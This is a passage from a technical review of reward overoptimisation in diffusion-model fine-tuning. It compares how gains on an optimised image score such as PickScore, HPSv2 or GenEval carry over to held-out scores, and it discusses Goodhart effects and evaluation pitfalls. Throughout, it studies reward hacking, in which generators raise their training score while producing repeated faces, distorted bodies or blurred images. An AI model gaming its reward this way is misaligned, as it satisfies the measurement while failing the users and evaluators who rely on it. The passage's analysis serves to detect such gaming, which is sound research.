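The same arithmetic gives a baseline for the plot in step 5. In the example, the held-out gain divided by the optimised gain equals the correlation between the two scores on ordinary images, 0.5 or 0.75. This holds whether the correlation comes from quality or from shared error. So a modest rise in a held-out score may be no more than you could have calculated before training. You can draw the baseline by generating several images per prompt with the original model, fitting a line that predicts the held-out score from the optimised one within each prompt, and extending it. If the checkpoints fall below the line, the relationship between the scores has weakened on the new images, as the extremal variant of Goodhart's law predicts.

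### Gold scores in language models

Gao and colleagues used a cleaner design, in which the true objective is known. Tracking true quality during optimisation would have taken a very large number of human votes, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and called its output the gold score. They compared 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, marking the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They set aside 10% of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised the smaller models' scores and recorded how the gold score changed.

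They describe the results in terms of $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where the divergence is between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning respectively, the gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly optimisation helps and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit erodes. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

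Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. They found that it grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no benefit, and collecting more votes raises the limit very slowly. If the law held for images, doubling a dataset the size of HPSv2's, with 645,000 pairs, would raise the limit by less than 3%. That is a big if, because Aouad and colleagues tested only language models. But it suggests that the held-out curve will normally flatten at some point, even with a carefully built score.

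### What a composite of image scores can certify

When image papers use this design, their "gold" score is usually an existing preference score with errors of its own, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold score is the truth by definition because it produced the labels. Gao and colleagues warned that results from their artificial setting might not carry over to real ones, because reward models can be substantially correlated with one another.

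Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, use a composite of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. They divide each score by the original model's value and average the three results, so the original model gets 1.00. These are their figures for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with Flow-GRPO on three different targets:

| Training target | HPSv2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Composite |
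| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| GenEval | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy of text in the image | 0.274 | 0.82 | 3.07 | 0.88 |
| PickScore | 0.329 | 1.40 | 3.46 | 1.16 |

The composite detected the damage from the first two targets, neither of which measures image quality. All three scores fell, and the example images look much worse. Such a fall is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence of a problem, since preference scores can also be lower for a method that produces restrained colour, as seems to have happened with APG.

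A rise in held-out scores is weaker evidence. The model trained on PickScore scored 1.16 on the composite, but Wang and colleagues report that it drew nearly identical faces from different random seeds and gave people distorted bodies. The composite scores each image separately, so it could not have detected the repeated faces. It could have detected the distorted bodies but didn't. Adding more scores of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. In the best-of-100 example, if three held-out scores each have errors that correlate at 0.5 with the optimised score's, their average also rises by 2.66. Averaging reduces the errors that the three scores don't share, but not the errors they share with the optimised score.

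The composite also combines its parts somewhat arbitrarily. ImageReward supplies about two-thirds of the rise to 1.16, largely because its average is close to zero. Adding 1 to every ImageReward score would change none of its predicted preferences but would lower the composite from 1.16 to 1.11. A better method is to subtract the original model's average from each score and divide by the standard deviation of that model's scores, much as Gao and colleagues did with their gold score. Reporting every score separately is better still.

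Wang and colleagues also had people compare images from their method with images from the baselines, using 100 pairs, which gives a win rate a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. According to the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, these comparisons covered the GenEval and text tasks but not PickScore, the one target for which the composite score did not match how the images looked.

### Comparing models at the same optimised score

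As with DDPO and DRaFT, a slow method can look safer than a fast one just because it has optimised the training score less. According to the same supplement, adding a KL penalty with $\beta=0.04$ to Flow-GRPO made training on text accuracy much less efficient. If the run with the penalty has better held-out scores after the same number of steps, the penalty may only have delayed the damage.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either the optimised score or the gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can affect them a lot. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the optimised score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with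 a larger gap between the scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, compared seven training methods at nearly equal scores. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION aesthetic predictor and stopped each method when its score approached 6.0. Then they measured twelve other things, including three preference scores. Their own method, SGPO, divides denoising into three stages and rewards something different in each. The table shows the original model and three of the trained ones:

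| Model | Aesthetic score (optimised) | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 |
| B2DiffusionRL | 6.029 | 21.09 | 0.965 | 0.279 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 |

The seven methods had nearly the same aesthetic scores, but their ImageReward scores ranged from 0.676 (for the method TDPO) to 0.998. A results table with only the optimised score would not have shown this difference.

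The comparison should also include the original model. Yan and colleagues print its results in grey and leave it out of their rankings, in which SGPO comes first or second on all twelve measures. However, none of the seven methods matches the original on HPSv2. SGPO does less damage than its rivals at this aesthetic score, but whether it improves on the original depends on which held-out score you use.

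The matching could also be tighter. The final aesthetic scores range from 5.959 to 6.072, and the largest gain is 25% greater than the smallest. B2DiffusionRL, the method closest to SGPO on ImageReward, had a 14% larger aesthetic gain than SGPO. Interpolating between the held-out scores of the checkpoints on either side of the target aesthetic score would be a simple remedy.

A comparison at a single target score may also be unrepresentative, since one method can lead at 6.0 and another at 6.5. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at several aesthetic scores. They report that SGPO led at all of them and performed well until the score reached about 7.

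They also tested unseen prompts, in a separate experiment with a different design. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX on Pick-a-Pic's training prompts, with PickScore as the target, and evaluated them on the dataset's test prompts. SGPO beat Flow-GRPO on all five measures. However, they ran both methods for the same number of epochs rather than to the same PickScore, so this doesn't show how the methods would compare at equal PickScores.

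Models trained on different rewards cannot be compared at equal training scores. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* compares training on HPSv3 with training on its own reward model, and tracks PickScore as the held-out score over 150 steps. A given HPSv3 value has no equivalent on the other reward model's scale. One option is to measure each rise in standard deviations of the original model's scores on that reward. Another is to compare the runs at the checkpoints where each reaches its highest held-out score, but the images then have to be evaluated with another score that was not used to choose those checkpoints.

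### Counting images that improve on every score

Even a well-matched comparison of averages can mislead. Suppose a tuned model makes one image for each of five prompts, and two scores change as follows:

| Prompt | Change in score A | Change in score B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 |

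Both averages rise by half a point, but only the first image improves on both scores. Most of the gain in B comes from a single image.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* introduced two measures for this problem. The joint domination rate (JDR) is the share of images that beat the original model's image on every score, and the joint collapse rate (JCR) is the share that lose on every score. With $K$ scores and $N$ images,

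$$\text{JDR}_K=\frac{\#\{\text{images better on all } K\}}{N},\qquad \text{JCR}_K=\frac{\#\{\text{images worse on all } K\}}{N}$$

In the example both rates are 20%. The earlier comparison of shared and per-prompt targets used the same two measures, with four scores.

If nothing has really changed and the scores are independent, each score rises for half of the images by chance. The joint domination and joint collapse rates are then both 25% for two scores and 6.25% for four. The paper's method reached joint domination rates well above these levels, at 47.98% on ICT and HP and 17.10% on those two plus CLIP and HPS.

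But preference scores aren't independent, and correlation raises the chance level. If the changes in two scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, both rise for a third of the images even when nothing has improved. With four such scores, all of them rise for a fifth of the images, which is more than the reported joint domination rate of 17.10%. The evidence for a real improvement is that the joint collapse rate was only 2.39%, when without a real change it would be as high as the joint domination rate. The two rates therefore need to be reported together. The actual chance level is also easy to measure by comparing the original model with itself on two sets of random seeds.

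The 47.98% joint win rate on ICT and HP isn't evidence of transfer, because the method optimised both scores. It also adds almost nothing to the separate win rates of 56.43% and 85.23%, which would give a joint rate of 48.1% if wins on the two scores were independent. The four-score figure doesn't come from a held-out test either, because CLIP and HPS were also training targets, at least until the method dropped them. The same calculation on held-out scores would be more informative.

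The joint domination rate also depends on how many images each prompt gets. Suppose a model's true improvement on a score is half the standard deviation between images for the same prompt. With one independent image from each model, the improved model wins on 64% of prompts. With scores averaged over 16 images per prompt from each model, it wins on 92%. A low joint domination rate may therefore reflect the randomness of single images, and rates from papers that use different numbers of images per prompt aren't comparable.

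### How the test gets spoiled

Using a held-out score to choose a checkpoint is the easiest way to spoil the score. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their averages differed only by independent measurement error, the highest-scoring one would appear about 1.9 standard errors better than it was. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* reports each baseline at its best checkpoint, so whichever score defined "best" is no longer held out for that baseline. Wang and colleagues handled this better for their GenEval and text tasks by monitoring PickScore during training and leaving it out of the composite they used to judge the result.

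Scores can also enter training less visibly. SGPO uses the similarity between the image and the prompt, measured by a model such as CLIP, to decide where its last stage begins and to adjust its reward in the middle stage. CLIPScore, one of the twelve measures in its comparison, is therefore not held out for SGPO. The last stage also rewards images for staying close to the original model's. The comparison gives no FID for the original model, which suggests that the original model's images were the reference for calculating FID. If so, SGPO was also trained on something close to what FID measures in this comparison.

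Filtering causes the same problem. The Pareto-guided method uses GPT-4o to detect collapse, and each detection also sends training back to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, so this may well be a good safeguard. But GPT-4o would be a poor choice to judge the final images, because training has already removed the faults it can detect.

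The same paper has a real example of higher averages hiding images that scored worse. One of its baselines trained on ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS in the ratio 2:2:3:3. Average ICT rose from 0.8965 to 0.8974 and average HP from 0.7754 to 0.7770, but only 26.23% of images improved on both, barely more than chance. The CLIP averages look unreliable, because all 15 tuned models have a higher average than the original model, yet 14 of them beat it on fewer than half of the prompts. The original model's average may come from a different run. Averages and win rates should be calculated from the same set of images.

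Finally, a difference can be too small to be reliable given the sample size. The paper presents a fall in the joint collapse rate, from 2.57% for the best baseline to 2.39%, as a sign that its method suppresses reward hacking. Out of 1,632 images, those rates correspond to 42 and 39 images, and a difference of three could easily be chance.

Using more prompts would reduce that kind of error, but it wouldn't show how much the result would change if someone trained the model again. Measuring that requires repeating the whole training run with different random seeds. Yan and colleagues show the spread over three seeds on their training curves. If two methods differ by less than repeated runs of the same method do, the comparison hasn't shown that either is better, however many prompts it used.

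## What has been found to transfer between scores

A gain on one score often fails to appear on others, but this depends on what the training rewarded. When researchers rewarded only object counts or lettering, preference scores usually fell. When they rewarded one preference score, some of the others rose and some fell, and the same pair of scores could give opposite results in different experiments.

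### From an aesthetic score to ImageReward

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one score and evaluated it with another, using three pairs: the LAION aesthetic predictor evaluated with ImageReward, HPSv2 with PickScore, and PickScore with HPSv2. They plotted each held-out score against the optimised one to compare methods at the same optimised score. In all three pairs, DDPO and the backpropagation method AlignProp had lower held-out scores than the paper's own method, TDPO, which estimates a separate reward for every denoising step.

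The curves also show that, in at least one case, faster learning hurt held-out scores, and not only because it reached a higher training score. Zhang and colleagues ran DDPO with 2 weight updates per epoch, then with 100 at a lower learning rate. The second run learned faster, but its held-out scores were worse at the same training score.

The methods ranked in the same order on eight animals outside the training prompts, such as a snail and a lobster. But the paper plots its results as curves without giving the numbers, and it counts even a slow rise in the held-out score as overoptimisation, although imperfect correlation between the scores would be enough to produce one. Two of the three pairs are also weak tests, because HPSv2 and PickScore use the same version of CLIP here. ImageReward has a BLIP backbone, which makes it a better test of a model trained on the aesthetic predictor.

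Zhang and colleagues compared example images from AlignProp and DDPO at an aesthetic score of about 7. The AlignProp images shared one painting style. The DDPO images looked like photographs, with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for a shark. When Black and colleagues used DDPO with the same scoring model, generator and list of animals, they got drawings. The features that a generator's images come to share evidently depend on details of the training run as well as on the scoring model.

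*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports aesthetic scores and ImageReward for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The original model had an aesthetic score of 5.40 and an ImageReward of 0.90. DDPO raised the aesthetic score to 6.83, but ImageReward fell to 0.27. DRaFT raised the aesthetic score to 7.22, with an ImageReward of 0.19. Both results come from the last checkpoint before Lee and colleagues judged the model to be over-optimised, so later checkpoints would presumably look worse.

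However, the standard deviations of those two ImageReward results are 1.01 and 0.64. They presumably describe the spread between repeated runs, since the original model's is only 0.01. If each method had three runs, DDPO's fall would be about one standard error and DRaFT's about two. It is safer to conclude that some runs lost much of their ImageReward score and others did not.

Yan and colleagues' comparison, described in the previous section, stopped earlier, at an aesthetic score of 6.0, when DDPO had barely lowered ImageReward. The two experiments suggest that most of the loss in ImageReward comes after 6.0, though differences between the set-ups could also explain the different results.

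A generator can reach a high aesthetic score without lowering its ImageReward. Lee and colleagues' method, DAV, alternates between searching for high-scoring images and training the generator on them. It reached an aesthetic score of 8.04 with an ImageReward of 0.95. They also tested DAS, which searches during sampling and leaves the model's weights unchanged. DAS matched DRaFT's aesthetic score of 7.22, but its ImageReward was 1.07. Its images were also as varied as the original model's, with an average perceptual distance of 0.65, compared with 0.46 for DRaFT.

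Results on how well TDPO transfers are mixed. It transferred better than DDPO in Zhang and colleagues' curves, but came last in Yan and colleagues' comparison, well behind DDPO. In Lee and colleagues' results, TDPO had an ImageReward of 0.51 and DDPO had 0.27, a difference well within the noise. A method that transfers well in one implementation may not do so in another.

### From one preference score to another

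*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* has the fullest set of pairings. It tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on each of four scores separately and counted how often each tuned model's image beat the original model's. ICT and HP are the two scores described earlier that come partly from artificially enriched images.

| Trained on | ICT win rate (%) | HP win rate (%) | CLIP win rate (%) | HPS win rate (%) |
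| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICT | 57.0 | 36.8 | 47.1 | 48.7 |
| HP | 52.5 | 90.3 | 44.3 | 57.3 |
| CLIP | 49.0 | 47.1 | 52.6 | 46.8 |
| HPS | 50.1 | 41.7 | 37.1 | 88.3 |

With 1,632 prompts, the standard error is about 1.2 points. Of the twelve results on scores the model was not trained on, seven are clearly below 50%, three are ties, and only two are above 50% by more than chance would easily explain. The CLIP row is not very informative, because the model trained on CLIP barely beat the original even on CLIP.

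Transfer also differs by direction. Training on HP raised ICT slightly, but training on ICT lowered HP for nearly two-thirds of prompts. This can't happen in the previous section's simple model with normally distributed scores. In that model, if selecting for high HP raises ICT, then selecting for high ICT must raise HP, because both effects depend on the same correlation. The opposite results suggest that at least one run produced images for which the usual relationship between the two scores no longer held.

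HP and HPS show the same asymmetry, but the evidence for it is weaker. The model trained on HP beat the original on HPS for 57% of prompts, while the model trained on HPS beat the original on HP for 42%. But the HP-trained model's average HPS was lower than the original's, 0.2809 against 0.2856. The model trained on CLIP had a higher average HPS than the original but won on only 47% of prompts. A few extreme images or a mix-up between runs could explain these mismatches. For HP and ICT, the averages agree with the win rates.

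The PickScore run in *GRPO-Guard* is the clearest case of transfer between preference scores. It raised both HPSv2 and ImageReward, but it also produced the repeated faces and distorted bodies described in the previous section. He and colleagues saw a similar but milder result when they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2. They judged that the images improved considerably, but that Flow-GRPO added unnecessary and sometimes unwanted detail.

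### HPS training on a weak model and a stronger one

Hong and colleagues tracked eight scores while they trained Janus-Pro, a model that interprets and generates images. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter version to score higher on HPS, it gained on HPS and the aesthetic predictor but lost on two checks of whether the image matched the prompt. These checks were Grounding DINO, an object detector, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge the match. The full training runs lasted about 3,000 steps, but the plots for HPS stop at step 1,200 because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

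Training on either prompt check did the reverse, steadily raising the trained score while lowering HPS, the aesthetic predictor and DeQA (an image-quality score). PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another measure of prompt-matching) didn't rise consistently in any run. PickScore didn't rise with HPS even though they share a backbone, so a shared backbone doesn't guarantee that a gain will carry over.

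Hong and colleagues conclude that the models exploited their rewards. Their benchmark results complicate that conclusion. On the WISE benchmark, GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality:

| Trained on | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (original model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
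| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

For the smaller model, HPS training raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452. It also raised consistency with the prompt, although both prompt checks had fallen during training. These figures presumably come from a checkpoint before the collapse.

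One possible reason for the conflict is that the 1B model was poor before training. Preference scores can be used to separate badly made images from decent ones, so training on them may remove the worst faults before the scores' biases do much damage. The 7B model had fewer such faults to remove. HPS training lowered its realism from 0.547 to 0.475, close to the 1B model's realism after training. Results on two other benchmarks, which also use language models as judges, fit this explanation fairly well. Across all three benchmarks, HPS training raised five of the six measures for the 1B model and lowered five of the six for the 7B model.

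Attractive colours could also have influenced GPT-4o's judgement of realism. That seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because GPT-4o rated the 7B model's HPS-trained images as more attractive and less realistic. The choice of prompts could matter too, because some WISE prompts require knowledge of the world, such as what people eat at the Mid-Autumn Festival, while an object detector tests something different.

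GPT-4o's realism ratings rose, but the HPS-trained 1B model's score on EvalAlign fell slightly, from 0.764 to 0.757. EvalAlign, one of the paper's other benchmarks, measures how faithfully an image's content matches reality. The rise in GPT-4o's ratings is therefore weak evidence that the model drew fewer malformed objects.

During training on ORM, the 1B model's HPS and aesthetic-predictor scores fell, yet GPT-4o rated the resulting images higher on all three qualities, including aesthetics. A fall in these scores during training is therefore not enough to conclude that the images became less attractive. Without human votes, it is unclear whether GPT-4o or the aesthetic predictor was closer to the truth.

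### From CLIP to preference scores

CLIP is a useful contrast, because it never saw a human vote. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP alone and recorded four average scores every 100 steps:

| Change from the original model | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP (optimised) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
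| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

At step 200, the model had made nearly half of its eventual gain on CLIP, and its HPS and HP scores had barely fallen. Over the last 100 steps, CLIP rose by only 0.7 percentage points and HP fell by another 3.4. The percentages understate the loss on HPS, since an average of 0.26 leaves little room for large relative changes. The 2.78% fall in HPS is about 0.7 points on the 100-point scale, which by the rough conversion given earlier corresponds to a prediction that only a third of people would choose the trained model's image.

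HPS stayed level for the first half of the gain in CLIP score and fell only after that. If raising CLIP always lowered HPS, HPS should have started to fall as soon as CLIP rose. The timing therefore suggests that the fall was not a trade-off, although the paper offers these figures as evidence of "intrinsic conflicts among rewards". The paper also describes the later CLIP-trained images as pixelated and blurred, which few people would accept in exchange for a closer match to the prompt.

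Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 on CLIPScore with a method called AC-Flow, which estimates how promising each partly finished image is and penalises departures from the original model. Averaged over three random seeds, CLIPScore rose from 29.37 to 32.93, HPSv2 from 27.67 to 30.59 and ImageReward from 0.13 to 1.20.

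The ImageReward gain looks inflated, however, because the original model's score is suspiciously low. He et al. measured 0.83 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a closely related model, on the same collection of prompts. Every other fine-tuned model in Fan et al.'s comparison also scored at least 0.79. Even RAFT, which raised CLIPScore by only 0.36 and lowered HPSv2, added 0.66 to ImageReward. The original model's score may therefore have been lowered by its sampling settings, such as the guidance scale.

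Comparing the fine-tuned models with one another avoids that baseline. AC-Flow had the highest CLIPScore, 1.96 above the runner-up, and it also scored higher than that model by 2.30 on HPSv2 and 0.15 on ImageReward. This is reasonable evidence that the CLIPScore gain transfers, especially to ImageReward, which doesn't share CLIP's backbone.

Without the penalty, AC-Flow reached a CLIPScore of 30.43 and left HPSv2 unchanged, at 27.65. The penalty may therefore explain part of the difference from the CLIP experiment with DRaFT. The two experiments also used different generators and training methods. DRaFT, unlike AC-Flow, needs CLIP's gradient. Nobody seems to have varied the penalty, generator and training method one at a time.

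AC-Flow's gain also came with a loss of variety. The average distance between images fell 42%, from 4.77 to 2.77, which Fan and colleagues call "slightly lower diversity".

### Rewarding object counts and lettering

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on GenEval and on the accuracy of lettering in the image, neither of which measures image quality. They then generated four images for each of 200 DrawBench prompts and computed scores that had not been used in these baseline runs. Diversity in the table is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

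| Training | GenEval | Lettering | Aesthetic predictor | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.60 | 4.80 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Same, light KL penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 0.64 | 5.15 | 22.5 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
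| GRPO on lettering | 0.52 | 0.93 | 4.67 | 21.82 | 0.61 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Same, light KL penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.64 | 0.86 | 5.08 | 22.45 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| DiffusionNFT on GenEval, 400 steps | 0.94 | 0.68 | 4.23 | 21.85 | 0.62 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| Same, KL penalty, 400 steps | 0.72 | 0.54 | 4.87 | 22.54 | 1.14 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| Same, KL penalty, 1,200 steps | 0.90 | 0.51 | 4.55 | 21.96 | 0.89 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

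Training on GenEval with unmodified GRPO raised that score from 0.63 to 0.95 but lowered all four quality scores. HPSv3 fell by 2.97, compared with a gap of 2.23 between Flux-dev and the older Stable Diffusion XL on HPSv3's own benchmark, though that benchmark uses different prompts. Training on lettering also lowered all four quality scores, and reduced GenEval from 0.63 to 0.52. The GenEval-trained and lettering-trained models in *GRPO-Guard* also scored lower on HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward after training, so two groups have found the same pattern with the same generator.

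With a light KL penalty ($\beta=0.01$) and no division by the standard deviation, the GenEval run ended at 0.81 with an HPSv3 of 10.17, above the original model's. The penalty seems to account for most of the improvement in HPSv3, since removing the division without adding the penalty gave only 6.91. But the penalised model gained just over half as much on GenEval as the unpenalised model, which might also have had a respectable HPSv3 when it passed 0.81.

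The runs with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the generator's velocity directly, are closer to a fair comparison. After 1,200 steps, the penalised model scored 0.90 on GenEval and 10.04 on HPSv3, while the unpenalised one scored 0.94 and 5.66. The last 0.04 of GenEval alone is unlikely to account for a gap of more than 4 points in HPSv3, so the penalty probably did more than slow the training down.

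In the run with a KL penalty, HPSv3, PickScore and ImageReward also rose and then fell as GenEval improved. HPSv3 went from 9.70 to 11.51 and back down to 10.04 as GenEval went from 0.63 to 0.72 and then 0.90. The penalty delayed the decline on these three scores but did not prevent it, and the aesthetic predictor's score fell throughout.

### The findings in one table

Except where the table gives win rates, the sizes are averages before and after training.

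| Type of target | Trained on | Method and generator | Measured on | Direction | Size | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference or aesthetic | Aesthetic predictor | DDPO, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ImageReward | Below TDPO at the same aesthetic score | Curves only | Zhang and colleagues |
| Preference or aesthetic | Aesthetic predictor | DDPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5, stopped near 6.0 | ImageReward | Slightly down | 0.916 to 0.897 | Yan and colleagues |
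| Preference or aesthetic | Aesthetic predictor | DDPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5, reached 6.83 | ImageReward | Down, very noisy | 0.90 to 0.27 | Lee and colleagues |
| Preference or aesthetic | Aesthetic predictor | DRaFT, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReward | Down, noisy | 0.90 to 0.19 | Lee and colleagues |
| Preference or aesthetic | Aesthetic predictor | DAS search, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReward | Up | 0.90 to 1.07 | Lee and colleagues |
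| Preference or aesthetic | PickScore | Flow-GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv2; ImageReward | Both up | 0.293 to 0.329; 1.06 to 1.40 | *GRPO-Guard* |
| Preference or aesthetic | HPS | DRaFT, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | ICT; HP; CLIP | Level; down; down | Wins 50%; 42%; 37% | *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* |
| Preference or aesthetic | HP | DRaFT, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | HPS; ICT; CLIP | Up; slightly up; down | Wins 57%; 52%; 44% | *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* |
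| Preference or aesthetic | HPS | Reinforcement learning, Janus-Pro-1B | Aesthetic predictor; PickScore; prompt checks | Up; no trend; down | Curves only | Hong and colleagues |
| Preference or aesthetic | HPS | Reinforcement learning, Janus-Pro | GPT-4o's realism ratings | Up for 1B; down for 7B | 0.355 to 0.452; 0.547 to 0.475 | Hong and colleagues |
| Image-text similarity | CLIP | DRaFT, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | ICT; HPS; HP | Up; down; down | +6.16%; −2.78%; −4.38% | *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* |
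| Image-text similarity | CLIPScore | AC-Flow, Stable Diffusion 3 | HPSv2; ImageReward | Both up, doubtful baseline | 27.67 to 30.59; 0.13 to 1.20 | Fan and colleagues |
| Objects or lettering | GenEval | GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv3; ImageReward | Both down | 9.70 to 6.73; 0.83 to 0.73 | He and colleagues |
| Objects or lettering | GenEval | GRPO with light KL penalty, same generator | HPSv3; ImageReward | Both up | 9.70 to 10.17; 0.83 to 0.97 | He and colleagues |
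| Objects or lettering | Lettering | GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv3; GenEval | Both down | 9.70 to 8.11; 0.63 to 0.52 | He and colleagues |
| Objects or lettering | Grounding DINO or ORM | Reinforcement learning, Janus-Pro-1B | HPS; aesthetic predictor | Both down | Curves only | Hong and colleagues |

### Trade-offs and shared biases

A fall on a held-out score may be acceptable if the image improves in the way the user needs. A designer who needs correct lettering might accept a duller background, and someone who needs eleven teapots might accept a lower HPSv3 score. He et al. found some sign of real gains in counting. They trained a model using GRPO without a penalty on prompts with one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The original model was right 1% of the time and the trained model 28%. A model that had only memorised its training prompts wouldn't have improved, though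 the result would be less impressive if the trained model's images caused the counting program to miscount.

One way to tell a trade-off from avoidable damage is to check whether another model reached the same optimised score without the loss. DRaFT and DAS both reached an aesthetic score of 7.22, but only DRaFT lost ImageReward, so that loss was avoidable. The training method of He and colleagues reached the same 0.95 on GenEval as unmodified GRPO, but scored 9.27 on HPSv3 instead of 6.73. That is still 0.43 below the original model, so at most 0.43 of the HPSv3 loss was necessary for better object placement.

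A drop in a held-out score may also come from a flaw in that score. The HPS-trained model's image got the lower CLIP score for 63% of prompts, but CLIP can penalise detail that the prompt didn't mention, and HPS training may have added such detail. An object detector is a better check, because it can still find the cat a prompt asked for when the image also contains books that the prompt didn't mention. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, HPS training lowered the detector's score too, which suggests that some of the loss in prompt-following there was real.

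A rise can mislead just as easily, especially when a paper reports few scores. After 1,200 steps, DiffusionNFT with a penalty scored higher than the original model on HPSv3, ImageReward and CLIPScore, but lower on PickScore, the aesthetic predictor and diversity. If He and colleagues had reported only three of these measures, their choice could have made the same model look like a success or a failure.

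A rise in held-out scores is more convincing when the training target has little in common with them. The best example among these studies is GRPO trained on GenEval with a light penalty. The target came from an object detector, yet PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 and the aesthetic predictor all rose, lettering improved from 0.58 to 0.64, and diversity barely changed. Several preference models give higher scores to vivid colour, but that shared bias could not have driven this training directly. Stronger effective guidance could still have contributed, though raising the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion 3.5 adds little to HPSv2.

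## Checking for faults that all the scores miss

Held-out scores can expose a fault only if at least one of them drops when the fault appears. Some faults leave most of the common scores unchanged, or raise them. A model can therefore gain on every held-out score and still draw deformed hands, or the same face in every picture. Finding such faults requires other measurements and, ultimately, people looking at the images.

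### Malformed objects

Hong and colleagues tested whether scores are lower for images with structural artefacts. They collected 202 pairs of images, each made from the same prompt, in which human annotators had judged one image clean and the other faulty. A score got one point if it was higher for the clean image, half a point for a tie, and nothing if it was higher for the faulty image. MANIQA in the table is another image-quality score.

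| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56 |
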